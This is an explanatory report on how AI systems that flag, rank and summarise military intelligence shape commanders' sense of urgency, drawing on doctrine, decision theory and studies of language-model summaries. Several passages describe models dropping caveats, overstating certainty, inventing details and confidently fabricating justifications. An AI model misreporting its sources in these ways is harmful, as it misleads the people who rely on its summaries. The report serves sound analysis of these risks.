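# How AI that summarises and ranks military intelligence affects what commanders treat as urgent

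## How intelligence reaches a commander, and where AI now filters it

Military intelligence is the gathering and analysis of information about an adversary and a force's operating conditions to help a commander make decisions. More information arrives than a commander could ever read, so staff officers shorten, sort and reword it on the way up. Part of that work is now done by decision-support systems, which are software that gathers information, analyses it or makes recommendations, but leaves the decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) notes that such systems go back to the 1970s. The early ones used decision trees that people wrote by hand. Current versions contain AI that can pick out vehicles in an image, score threats, or write summaries with a large language model, an AI system trained on text.

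In a large war, drones, radio intercepts, patrols and neighbouring units can send an army division's headquarters more reports overnight than its intelligence section can read before the morning briefing. The commander gets one page. According to *Priority Intelligence Requirement Management in Divisions and Corps* (Cline, Evans and Harrington, 2025), this is close to normal in large-scale combat, where the volume of sensor data overwhelms the intelligence staffs of divisions and corps, who then struggle to tell critical information from the rest.

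The 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, about 2,500 US service members on three ships, spent much of 2024 in the Pacific. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* describes how the unit's Marines who sort foreign intelligence and warn their superiors of local threats used generative AI for that work for the first time. Major Victor Castro, a communications officer, told reporters that the staff used it to summarise situation reports on both classified and unclassified systems. DefenseScoop's *Marines use generative AI tech during long deployment to the Pacific* quotes Captain Kristin Enzenauer on a tool from the company Vannevar Labs, which found mentions of the unit in foreign media and summarised them for the commanders, "probably biweekly". Captain Will Lowdon, who drafted daily intelligence reports with a language model, told Inside Telecom's source that the staff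 still had to validate the sources. These are users' impressions, mostly of time saved, and none of the officers described a check on what the summaries had left out. The practice has since spread. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* opens a general-purpose platform, GenAI.mil, to every Marine for material up to controlled unclassified information.

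"Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in a March 2026 post quoted at the start of *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Even if that holds, it leaves open how much of a decision other people, and now programs, have settled before the commander sees the options.

### The route of a report

Intelligence officers describe their work as a cycle. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) list its usual five phases as direction, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. They add that this is an ideal and that real work loops back to earlier phases. US doctrine adds evaluation and feedback, making six categories of activity. The count is the same in the 2013 and 2022 editions of *JP 2-0*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on joint intelligence. The Congressional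 Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises the 2022 edition.

Intelligence is first filtered before there is any report to read, when staff decide what to collect. Direction begins with a question, such as the 2013 manual's example, "Will the enemy attack within the next 72 hours?" Nobody can observe the answer directly, so the staff break it into smaller questions, such as whether an enemy corps has moved its artillery forward. In the collection phase, a manager sends a drone over the roads that the guns would have to use. Whatever it would have seen elsewhere goes unreported.

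Suppose the drone films guns on the move. In processing, a specialist turns the footage into a message in a standard format, just as linguists translate intercepts and others decode signals. Nitzl and colleagues say the main difficulty in this phase is having more data than anyone can process in a reasonable time. Somebody therefore has to choose what to process first. An analyst then compares the message with others, some of which may contradict it, and judges whether the guns point to an attack or an exercise. Under NATO procedure, the analyst expresses this judgement on a five-point scale from very likely to very unlikely, and separately rates their confidence in it as high, medium or low. The guns now take up half a sentence in a paragraph about enemy intentions. In dissemination, a briefer decides whether to include that paragraph and how high on the page to put it. The commander reads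 that an attack is likely, but may never be told about the guns on the road.

This filtering is deliberate, because a commander who received all the footage, intercepts and patrol reports would be worse informed in the time available. But when a decision cannot wait, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual calls for significant unanalysed information to bypass the chain and go to the commander and the analyst at the same time. Under the manual, analysts should also test their conclusions with rival hypotheses and devil's advocates, in case the enemy is feeding them what they expect to see.

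### Priority intelligence requirements

The question about the next 72 hours is a priority intelligence requirement, a question the commander has named as most important for the intelligence staff to answer. These requirements are the closest thing a headquarters has to the commander's own written statement of what is urgent.

The staff do most of the drafting. Any staff section may propose a requirement, the chief intelligence officer consolidates the proposals and recommends an order of priority, and the commander approves the list. Drones, linguists and analysts are assigned to these questions first, and the staff answer other valid questions as time and resources allow. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore want the list ranked and short enough for the available collectors to handle. This list and a matching list of questions about the commander's own forces make up the commander's critical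 information requirements. These requirements also channel information into, within and out of the headquarters, according to the Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020).

Before a sensor or a program can use a question such as "will they attack?", somebody has to translate it. According to Cline and colleagues, the staff first derive indicators, meaning information that would reflect an enemy's intention or capability. From each indicator they write specific requirements tied to a place and a time, such as whether there is artillery on a particular road tonight. Software can watch for the specific requirements but not for the answer to the original question, so if the translation was poor, even a perfectly accurate detector will be watching the wrong road.

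Cline and colleagues report that observers of US Army training exercises keep finding lists of requirements that staffs have not developed properly and update too seldom. In the monograph *CCIR for Complex and Uncertain Environments*, Spinuzzi, a US Army major, found that commanders fighting insurgents had invented their own ways of writing these requirements, often in direct contradiction to doctrine. He blamed the doctrine, which he called ambiguous and overly complex. The best standard a headquarters has for checking whether its software surfaces the right information is therefore the commander's list, which may be poorly developed or a week old.

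An alert can be correct and prompt but still not help a commander with the decision at hand. Commanders also give their staff what the Joint Staff J7 paper calls "wake-up criteria", events for which someone should wake them at night. Many of these are tactical, and the paper warns that they can draw a senior commander's attention away from the larger decisions that only he or she can make. The naval equivalent is pages of "call me when" instructions. CIMSEC's *The Currency of Mission Command* grants that these take the guesswork out of notifying the captain, but observes that the reason for the call can get lost.

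The Joint Staff J7 paper finds that at higher headquarters, most of the information behind major decisions comes from conversations and considered assessments, and little comes from the operations-room floor. If so, filtering incoming reports can have only limited influence there, and the software should affect a division commander with hours to decide more directly than a theatre commander with weeks. This may not hold if the assessments themselves are based on filtered reports, as they increasingly may be.

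### Flagging, ranking and summarising by machine

Filtering here means any process that determines which information a person sees and how prominently. It includes flagging, ranking and summarising, which are worth distinguishing because they go wrong in different ways.

Flagging marks an item as needing attention because it passes a threshold. An image-recognition program, for instance, scores how closely a shape in a photograph resembles an artillery piece and draws a box around it if the score is high enough. If the threshold is too low, the program also flags many tractors, and raising it too far causes the program to miss real guns. Flags can also follow rules that users write. Palantir, a US software company, claims that its MetaConstellation platform draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media, and notifies operators when a condition they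 have set is met. Wood and colleagues, who describe the product, caution that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without checking it. Flagging is poorly suited to detecting missing activity, such as seasonal training that did not take place or a general absent from a parade, because a program that looks for objects will not flag an absence unless someone has specified what should be there. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider this kind of evidence especially valuable against deception.

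Ranking puts reports, threats or targets in order of importance. It deletes nothing, but a busy reader stops partway down the list and misses the items below. Somebody also has to choose how importance is measured. Nitzl and colleagues explain that traditional keyword search, for example, lists texts higher the more often they contain the search terms, whether or not they answer the analyst's question. The German demonstrator they studied, deepCOM, processes the question as a whole and displays an answer first, with references to the full texts. This is surely more convenient, but it means the analyst sees a machine's interpretation of the sources before the sources themselves.

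Summarising replaces one or more reports with a shorter text. DeepCOM reduces each paragraph to a sentence, which leaves between a third and a half of the original length, and it does so mainly by leaving out parts of sentences. In an intelligence report, the part that looks dispensable may well be "according to a single source". In tests with other settings, the summaries generally worked very well, but the model added too much knowledge from its training data. A summary can therefore omit information that was in the reports and add information that was in none of them. Readers of a ranked list can still scroll down to the lower items, but readers of a summary have to open the original to find out what is missing, which is the work the summary was meant to save them.

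Real products do several of these things at once. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, define an AI-enabled decision-support system by six functions. Their baseline was the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled platform for fusing intelligence, finding targets and supporting command. The last column below sorts the functions by whether they filter, a classification based on their examples but not made by them.

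| Function | What the software does | Does it filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in sensor reports, imagery, orders, chat and media feeds, and connects them in one knowledge base | Indirectly: data that never enters cannot come out |
| Generate | Produces insights for a particular user, such as likely threats and their priority for engagement | Yes: flagging and ranking |
| Enable | Lets users build their own dashboards, reports and workflows | Yes, by the user's own settings |
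| Automate | Drafts and sends orders, target assignments and situation reports | Partly: a situation report is a summary |
| Share | Passes information to other users, with redaction, prioritisation and automated summaries | Yes: all but flagging |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with other military systems | Hardly: it mostly replaces retyping |

The "share" function deserves as much attention as "generate", the one most people have in mind when they worry about AI and command. One example is software that prioritises what to send to users with little bandwidth. A headquarters with a slow data link may therefore receive only the intelligence that a program elsewhere has selected, and its staff cannot view the items left out.

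The products also mix different sorts of claim on one screen. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the tasks that vendors and governments propose into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction, and finds that products often span more than one category. Spotting an odd ship movement is situational awareness, while early warning of preparations for war is prediction and depends on human choices that no amount of data can make certain. Both may reach the commander as similar-looking alerts, though the prediction calls for much more doubt.

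### Trusting the filter too much or too little

A filter's effect on a decision depends on how much people rely on it. Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a form of it that closely fits intelligence staffs. Officers learn, sometimes painfully, to double-check what they hear, but when a system draws on many sources, they tend to believe it "already cross-checks everything" and stop checking. In the division headquarters, for example, the watch officer might stop opening the drone footage because the software has always been right so far.

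The bias produces two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on wrong output. For example, the program labels a row of wooden decoys as artillery, the officer passes this on, and the commander moves a reserve brigade to meet an attack that is not coming. An error of omission is failing to notice or act on something because the system did not raise it. This would happen if the real guns, hidden under camouflage nets, scored just below the threshold while a patrol report that mentioned them sat unread in the queue. Moving a brigade for nothing will prompt an inquiry, but the unread report may never be discovered, so a unit that counts only its false alarms will overestimate how reliable its software is.

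People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, when they reject an algorithm's advice even though it is right or more reliable than the alternative. An officer who has had two false alarms over decoys may dismiss a correct third alert and rely instead on a hurried estimate from a source with a worse record than the program's.

Calibrated reliance, which lies between these, means trusting a system as far as its actual accuracy justifies. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the classic case of an image classifier that learned from winter or European scenes and then has to find tanks in a desert. A staff with calibrated reliance would accept most of its detections in scenes like those it learned from and have a person check every detection in the desert. To do this, the staff would need to know how accurate the classifier is today, against the current enemy. Mikolic-Torreira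 and Probasco warn that classifiers can report wrong answers with high confidence, and that operators generally lack tools to tell them when an output is more likely to be wrong. Accuracy is even harder to judge with language models, which CSET has cautioned can present false information confidently and fabricate justifications for it. The remaining way to measure accuracy is to check the system's results by hand, including the reports it passed over.

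## Theory: why choosing and ordering reports shapes decisions

Commanders have limited time to read reports. Herbert Simon built a theory of organisations on this kind of limit in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). He argued that information uses up its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and most of the burden falls on readers rather than senders. According to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), Simon suggested that his friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it. Similarly, a drone report costs almost nothing to send, but if an officer needs three minutes to read one, a thousand of them take fifty hours.

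Organisations tend to overlook the limits on how much their staff can read. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, reproduces Simon's example of a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind during busy periods in world affairs. The ministry replaced them with much faster line printers, apparently without anyone asking whether the officials or the minister could read any faster.

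Simon's remedy was an "information condenser", a computer or an office that takes in more information than it puts out. In a passage that *Information and Attention* quotes, he told designers to begin with how much information a system allows an organisation to withhold from everyone else, instead of beginning, as they usually do, with the information it will supply. By this test, an alert feed that officers have to read on top of the old message queue makes things worse, however accurate the alerts are.

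A filter is therefore meant to withhold information, and it can withhold the wrong information. Karl Deutsch, a political scientist on the same panel, wanted some redundancy for this reason. As Caulfield summarises his reply, information should travel through an organisation by more than one route, so that a single bottleneck cannot eliminate something relevant.

### Keeping a matter off the agenda

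In the 1950s and 1960s, American scholars argued about who held power in cities. Some sociologists asked residents who had a reputation for power, while political scientists watched who won when officials made decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that both groups had missed a second face of power, which people exercise by keeping a matter from coming up for decision. They later called this nondecision-making. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nondecision Making*, certain people, perspectives, issues or conflicts then drop out of debate, which stays within what the participants regard as safe.

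A morning briefing acts as an agenda because it shapes which problems a commander considers. Suppose a commander is choosing between three ways of meeting an attack from the north. The choice is the commander's, but the eastern flank won't be discussed if a person or program has left out a patrol report about movement there.

Geoffrey Debnam, to whom Bachrach and Baratz replied in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), objected that their theory fails to separate nondecisions that somebody covertly causes from those that result from an institution's general bias. The distinction matters for software because the two problems need different remedies. If a vendor hid a topic on purpose, an investigator would look for the person responsible. More often, probably, nobody will have meant to hide anything. For example, a program that learned to find guns on roads might miss guns in a wood.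 An investigator would then need to measure what the program misses.

Omissions should be easier to measure here than they were in city politics, where a matter that never came up might leave no trace. If a headquarters keeps the reports that its software passed over, along with their scores, someone can later count how many were urgent.

### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

Warnings can also fail after reaching the right people. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) studies how Japan's attack in December 1941 surprised a government that could read top-secret Japanese codes. She wrote that the United States had never had so complete an intelligence picture of an enemy, and that the failure was "not for want of the relevant materials" (quoted in CIA, *Book review of Pearl Harbor*).

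She argued that the signals, the information pointing to the attack, were lost among the noise, incomplete and conflicting information that pointed elsewhere. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts that some intelligence suggested Japan would strike Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had made the Americans less alert, and planners had trouble believing that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. The Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study* reports that forty years later the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 cited the book for its parallels.

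Collecting more intelligence does not by itself make signals easier to pick out, because it also adds noise. Analysts cannot tell how important a report is from its text alone. They also need some idea of what the enemy might do. A program that scores reports depends on such an idea too, either written as rules by its designers or learned from past cases. A program that learned from past cases is likely to give low scores to reports of preparations for an attack unlike any of them.

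In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) re-examined Pearl Harbor using Bayesian reasoning, which revises a probability as each piece of evidence arrives. They found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which people misinterpreted at the time. The probabilities of the different attacks were relatively low, but they found the consequences serious enough for such an analysis to have been valuable to decision makers. Pearl Harbor would have been well down a list that ranked threats by likelihood alone, but higher on one that multiplied likelihood by harm. Their analysis has the benefit of hindsight, since anyone modelling the case today knows which evidence to include.

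### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work that software partly does into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Designers can choose any level of automation for each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic. These stages describe the work more exactly than the vague phrase "a human decides".

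A program that spots the enemy guns in drone footage and moves the report up the queue automates acquisition. A program that combines that sighting with radio intercepts and writes "attack likely" automates analysis. Recommending that the commander move the reserve brigade is decision selection, and sending the order is implementation. Filtering therefore falls in the first two stages. Flagging and ranking incoming reports are mostly acquisition, while summarising them, or ranking threats by what the enemy will probably do, is analysis. A headquarters can automate almost all of its acquisition and still leave decision selection entirely to people. Parasuraman and colleagues also distinguish displays that reorder or highlight items, which leave the raw data in view, from those that show only a selection.

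Some products cross these boundaries. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, give an example of what they consider good summarising. Instead of 40 updates about collapsed bridges, a battalion commander gets one message, which reports that the main supply route is compromised and recommends another route within four hours. The report about the supply route is a summary, but the recommendation belongs to decision selection.

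The model is more useful for describing a system than for predicting what its users will do. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber, a fellow automation researcher, that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Experiments are needed to find out whether it is safer to automate the early stages than the later ones.

### A thousand reports

Suppose 1,000 reports arrive overnight and 10 of them are urgent. A program flags 90% of the urgent reports and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The intelligence officer then receives 9 urgent reports and about 50 routine ones among the flagged items, so only about 15% of the flags are right. The share is this low because routine reports outnumber urgent ones by 99 to 1, so even a 5% error rate produces many more false flags than correct ones.

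Now suppose the officer recognises 95% of the urgent reports that the program shows. Together, the officer and the program catch 85.5% of all urgent reports (0.90 × 0.95). A more careful officer could raise this to at most 90%, because the program does not flag the other 10%.

The program's value depends on how overloaded its users are, as well as on its accuracy. An officer with time for only 59 reports would find about 0.5 urgent reports on average by picking at random, compared with 8 or 9 with the program's help. Without the program, the staff would have to read 900 reports to find as many. This is a strong argument for condensing. But a staff that could read all 1,000 reports with the same care would catch 95% of the urgent ones without the filter, compared with 85.5% with it.

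The officer could also read a random tenth of the unflagged reports, about 94 more, which raises the night's reading from 59 reports to 153. The sample has a one-in-ten chance of containing the missed report, so the total caught rises only from 85.5% to about 86.5%. The officer would find a missed report only about every ten or eleven nights, which is a small gain for so much extra reading. Random checks are more useful for estimating, over many nights, how often the program misses urgent reports.

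The calculation also assumes that the officer's recognition rate stays at 95%. More than five out of six flags in this example are false, and an officer who has opened dozens of false ones may start to skim. If the recognition rate fell to 70%, the share caught would drop to 63%, even with no change in the program.

### Who sets the threshold

Signal-detection theory, which grew partly out of work on radar, provides a rule for the best flagging threshold. Flag a report when

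P(evidence if urgent) ÷ P(evidence if routine) ≥ (P(routine) ÷ P(urgent)) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the report's features are in an urgent report than in a routine one. The first bracket on the right is the prior odds, 99 to 1 in this example. The second compares the harm of a false alarm with that of a miss, each measured against handling the report correctly. If a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, the right-hand side equals 1, and the program should flag anything that looks even slightly more like an urgent report than a routine one.

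The table shows how the rule affects a single program, assuming that the scores of urgent and routine reports follow two bell curves of the same width. The middle row shows the program from the example, whose threshold is best if a miss is as bad as about 58 false alarms.

| A miss is as bad as | Urgent reports flagged, of 10 | False flags, of 990 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
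| 10 false alarms | 7.5 | 12 | 38% |
| 58 false alarms | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 1,000 false alarms | 9.9 | 248 | 4% |

The program is equally good at telling urgent reports from non-urgent ones in every row. The rows differ only in how bad a miss is judged to be compared with a false alarm. If a miss is judged as bad as 10 false alarms, a report needs at least a 9% chance of being urgent to be flagged, so one with a 3% chance is not. If a miss is judged as bad as 58 false alarms, the cut-off is below 2%, and the same report is flagged. Whoever sets this ratio therefore decides what counts as urgent for everyone who relies on the flags.

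People can set the relative weight of misses and false alarms without noticing. An engineer who chooses a threshold because it flags a manageable sixty reports a night has in effect decided that a miss is as bad as 58 false alarms. The commander's priority intelligence requirements do not specify how many false alarms the commander would accept to avoid missing a report that answers one of them.

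The best threshold also changes with the situation. If an offensive is coming and 50 of the night's 1,000 reports are urgent, the prior odds against a report being urgent fall from 99 to 19, and the threshold should fall to about a fifth of its former value. A setting that suited a quiet month would then be much too strict. But each false alarm does more harm when the staff are busy, which favours a higher threshold. The right balance depends on the battle, so a commander is better placed to choose it than a programmer.

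### Summaries that lose their caveats

The calculations so far cover reports that the reader never sees. A summary can also do harm by including a report but leaving out its caveat.

Suppose a commander puts the chance of an attack at 20%. A source with a poor record then reports that the enemy is bringing up ammunition. Given that record, the report is only twice as likely if an attack is coming as if one is not, so the commander's estimate should rise to 33%. If the program misses the report, the estimate stays at 20%. If a summary includes the ammunition but leaves out the source's record, the commander may assume the source is good and treat the report as ten times as likely if an attack is coming, which would raise the estimate to 71%. Leaving out the record therefore causes a larger error here than missing the report, although missing the report would be worse if the source were excellent.

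A missing caveat is also harder to notice than a missed report. A search or a random check of the database may still find a missed report. But a report that reaches the commander without its caveat passes any test of whether urgent items got through, and the commander has no obvious reason to open the original.

Repetition makes the problem worse. If three reports all come from that same weak source and the summaries omit this, a reader who treats them as independent will raise their estimate from 20% to 67% on one person's word. Similarly, a commander who reads Matei and Reed's message about the supply route cannot tell whether the 40 updates behind it came from 40 patrols or from one rumour that 40 units passed on, and no change to the flagging threshold would correct this.

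### Human staffs have always filtered

All of these failures can happen without a computer. The staffs that overlooked the warnings before Pearl Harbor had no such software, and a tired captain can also leave out the words "according to a single source". Organisations have always steered their members' attention. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, list control systems, communication, corporate governance and incentives among the ways they do this.

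Matei and Reed add that staffs filter information inefficiently. Officers spend a lot of time collecting and sorting data by hand, and they make mistakes when they reconcile and reformat spreadsheets. Matei and Reed also cite a research review by Eppler and Mengis, which found that more information improves decisions only up to a point and then makes them worse. Matei and Reed therefore want AI to condense the incoming data and pass on only what is relevant to the commander's critical information requirements.

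Gilles Desclaux, Damien Marion and Bernard Claverie designed a process that addresses several of the concerns above. The commander and staff first define three to five requirements. Simple rules then raise alerts about plain facts such as bridge damage, while people and software work together on harder matters such as a change in the enemy's posture. The staff review how accurate the alerts are and adjust the thresholds. The headquarters would therefore still decide what counts as "urgent".

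The objection is largely right. AI should be compared with an overworked staff rather than a perfect reader, and a program that misses one urgent report in ten is far better than officers who never open nine reports in ten. But the benefits Matei and Reed cite are mostly gains in speed. In a simulation run by students at the US Military Academy, for example, AI decision aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 11.0 to 7.7 minutes, but that doesn't show whether the targets were the right ones. Matei and Reed also propose four measures of information flow: the volume of incoming data, the time needed to process it, the length of the decision cycle, and users' trust, which they would track by how often users adopt recommendations. None of these measures includes the number of urgent reports that nobody saw, and automation bias would raise the adoption rate even if the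 advice were no better.

Software still changes the problem, most clearly because many headquarters may share one filter. Suppose three headquarters receive the same report and each has a 10% chance of missing it. If their staffs err independently, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. If they use the same program with the same settings, all three will miss it one time in ten. Each headquarters' error rate is unchanged, but the redundancy Deutsch wanted is gone, and an enemy who learns to hide from one headquarters can hide from the others too.

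Real staffs are less independent than this because they share doctrine and training. In 1941, American planners shared the same disbelief. But staffs are not identical. A book on CIA failures, summarised in the biographical page *Roberta Mary (Morgan) Wohlstetter (born 1912)*, argues that the hypotheses analysts use to sort signals from noise vary with their unit's culture and identity. One unit may therefore notice something that another misses.

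When a report takes an hour to pass through three desks, three people have a chance to question it. A program that does the same work in seconds removes those chances unless someone adds a check. But its speed would also let a headquarters rerun last week's reports at a lower threshold to see what it had missed, which no human staff would have time to do.

A program's reasoning is also harder to question than an officer's. A commander can ask the briefer why the briefing leaves out the eastern flank. The answer may be incomplete or self-serving, but the commander knows the briefer and can ask further questions. An image classifier gives only a score, and a language model may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the omission. Testing can make up for some of this. Engineers can run a program on 10,000 old reports and count its errors, and few intelligence officers have had their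 judgement measured so thoroughly.

The last difference is who chooses the settings. An officer who leaves out a report answers to the commander, who can correct the mistake the next morning. A company's engineers or a procurement office may have chosen a program's threshold and training data years earlier, for customers in general. Users can often build their own dashboards, but doing so does not change what the underlying model has learned to treat as a threat. A commander who becomes worried about the east can redirect an intelligence officer with one sentence, but changing the model may mean sending a request to its maintainers and waiting for the next update.

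## Tests of language models: what changes when they summarise and rank

Researchers test a language model's summaries by comparing them with the original texts and counting the differences. Wood and colleagues note that suppliers advertise these models for writing briefings and draft reports, but almost all the published comparisons use civilian material such as medical papers, product reviews and news interviews. The tests therefore show which faults occur, but not how often they would occur in a division's intelligence section. Only one of the studies below measured the decisions readers then made, which were about choosing headsets and radios.

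### Omitted and invented content

Every summary omits something, so a test needs a standard for what the summary should keep. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) used experts' answers to questions about papers on microbes and cancer as that standard. Each of the four models tested gave 75 answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash invented or distorted something in 2 answers and GPT-5 Nano in 7, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did so in none. But each model left out material that the experts had included in their own answers, in 64 to 68 of the 75 cases, and the larger models omitted slightly more than the smaller ones.

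This is good evidence that newer, larger models rarely invent things when they work from a text they are given. They now leave things out more often than they invent them, although some of the missing material may have been trivial.

The models also tended to omit the same information, but the two smaller models never made the same invention or distortion. A headquarters that ran a second model over the same reports might therefore catch an invented detail, though both models could easily omit the same caveat.

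Models invent facts much more often when they have no source to work from. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, asked models whether news items were true or false. The models were wrong about 60% of the time on items from after their training ended. Most of these models were small, and a model with access to recent reports should do better. But an officer who asks a follow-up question about last night's fighting may not know whether any report contains the answer, and the German tool deepCOM has given wrong answers to questions whose answers were not in its sources.

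### Claims broader than the source

A summary can also be wrong because it makes a narrow finding sound general, even if it adds no facts. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes: a finding about particular patients became one about patients in general, a result reported in the past tense was restated in the present, or a description became a recommendation. One trial, for example, tested a diabetes drug at two doses for 26 weeks, but LLaMA 3.3 wrote that the drug was effective and safe for young people with the disease.

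The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, or their summaries, contained at least one such broad claim. The last column gives the results when the request also included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
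| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made most models worse, though they can only guess why. Staff therefore have reason not to rely on a carefully worded instruction as a safeguard.

The choice of model made a large difference, and newer models were not automatically more faithful summarisers. Newer models mostly produced more broad claims than older ones, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o, and the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. The newest models tested date from early 2025, so the figures do not describe current ones.

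Changes of tense matter more in intelligence summaries than in medical ones. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" in a medical summary makes the claim broader, which is not always an error and may do little harm. Changing "guns moved south on Tuesday" to "guns are moving south" can make old news look current. A summary that turns a description into a recommendation also moves from analysis into decision selection, often without the reader noticing.

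People overgeneralise too. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with human ones from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries. But the human writers were specialists writing for other specialists, and an exhausted staff officer might not do as well.

*Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may be less sceptical of broad scientific claims than people, partly because their developers may train them to trust scientific sources. If that is right, a model trained to trust official-looking text might also treat a formatted military report as more certain than its author intended, though nobody seems to have tested this.

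### Changes of tone

Framing means presenting the same facts in a way that makes them seem better or worse. Alessa and colleagues used one language model to label texts, and another model's summaries of them, as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original text's in 26% of cases, though some of these differences may be errors by the labelling model.

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study with fewer models, 9% to 13% of the summaries of news interviews turned a negative text neutral, and 7% to 9% turned a neutral text negative. The models therefore had no general tendency to make texts more or less alarming. In intelligence, a change from negative to neutral would make a worrying report look routine, and a change from neutral to negative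 would do the opposite.

The researchers then tested whether such changes affect decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read originals.

The 32-percentage-point gap is large, but the researchers chose examples in which the tone changed drastically, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier version's figures, at most 4% of any model's review summaries were complete reversals. The experiment therefore shows that a badly skewed summary can change a reader's choice, but not how much an ordinary summary does so, or whether a commander who can question staff would react like a shopper.

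AI summaries may drift furthest from the tone of their sources when there are few sources to summarise. *Soft Deception by Design* examined AI summaries of hotel reviews that were already in public use and found them more favourable than the reviews, especially for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. Intelligence sections may face the same problem, because they often have only two or three reports on the matter that worries them most.

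An enemy could also try to skew a summary by planting text in the sources. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries already give fake reviews too much weight.

### Long inputs and unstable rankings

Alessa and colleagues tested which parts of a text a summary draws on by splitting each source into thirds and measuring how similar the summary was to each. They counted a summary as skewed if it was clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle, and about 10% were. The average differences in the earlier version were small. On a scale where 1 is the closest match, summaries scored 0.83 to 0.86 for the beginning and 0.82 to 0.84 for the middle and end.

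Some of this emphasis may be justified, because many writers put their main point first. The emphasis is more worrying when software joins separate reports into one long input, since the first report may be first only because it arrived earliest.

The texts in this test were also short, at most about 3,000 words. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), a model extracted every requested detail from one paragraph of a report on hackers but did worse with full reports. Alessa and colleagues also cite work from 2023 and 2024 in which models answered questions more accurately when the answer was in an early or late document. A model may therefore give too little attention to a report in the middle of a night's traffic.

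Evidence about ranking is thinner. The studies that Alessa and colleagues cite found that the order of a list of options can affect which one a model chooses, and that switching from positive to negative wording can change its decision. None of them tested ranking military reports by urgency. In the closest thing to a direct test, Alessa and colleagues shuffled the sentences of product reviews before one model, Llama 3 8B, summarised them. The share of summaries whose tone differed from the original rose from 14.5% to 21.2%, although shuffling also makes a text harder to follow.

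If rankings are similarly unstable, the reports near the cut-off are affected most. An officer with time for 59 reports will probably see the most alarming one whatever the order of the input. But whether the officer reads the report ranked around sixtieth may depend on when it arrived. A headquarters could measure this easily by running the same reports through its software in several orders and counting how many cross the cut-off.

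### Whether "possibly" survives

Like NATO procedure, the US guidance in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) treats likelihood and confidence as separate judgements, so a summary can lose either one.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measured how often models change the degree of certainty when they reword a text. In one example, a radiology report gave a tentative interpretation of a feature of a scan, which a small model, Qwen3 8B, reworded as fact. In the worst case, certainty changed in 75% of outputs. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to strengthen a claim as to weaken it. Instructions to preserve uncertainty reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

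Repeated rewriting especially concerns armed forces because a report may pass through several headquarters. In scientific texts, most of the change came in the first rewrite, but in medical texts it built up over successive rewrites. Suppose three headquarters each use a model that has a 10% chance of dropping a caveat. If the chances are independent, the caveat survives all three rewrites only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), although each headquarters sees its own model keep caveats 90% of the time.

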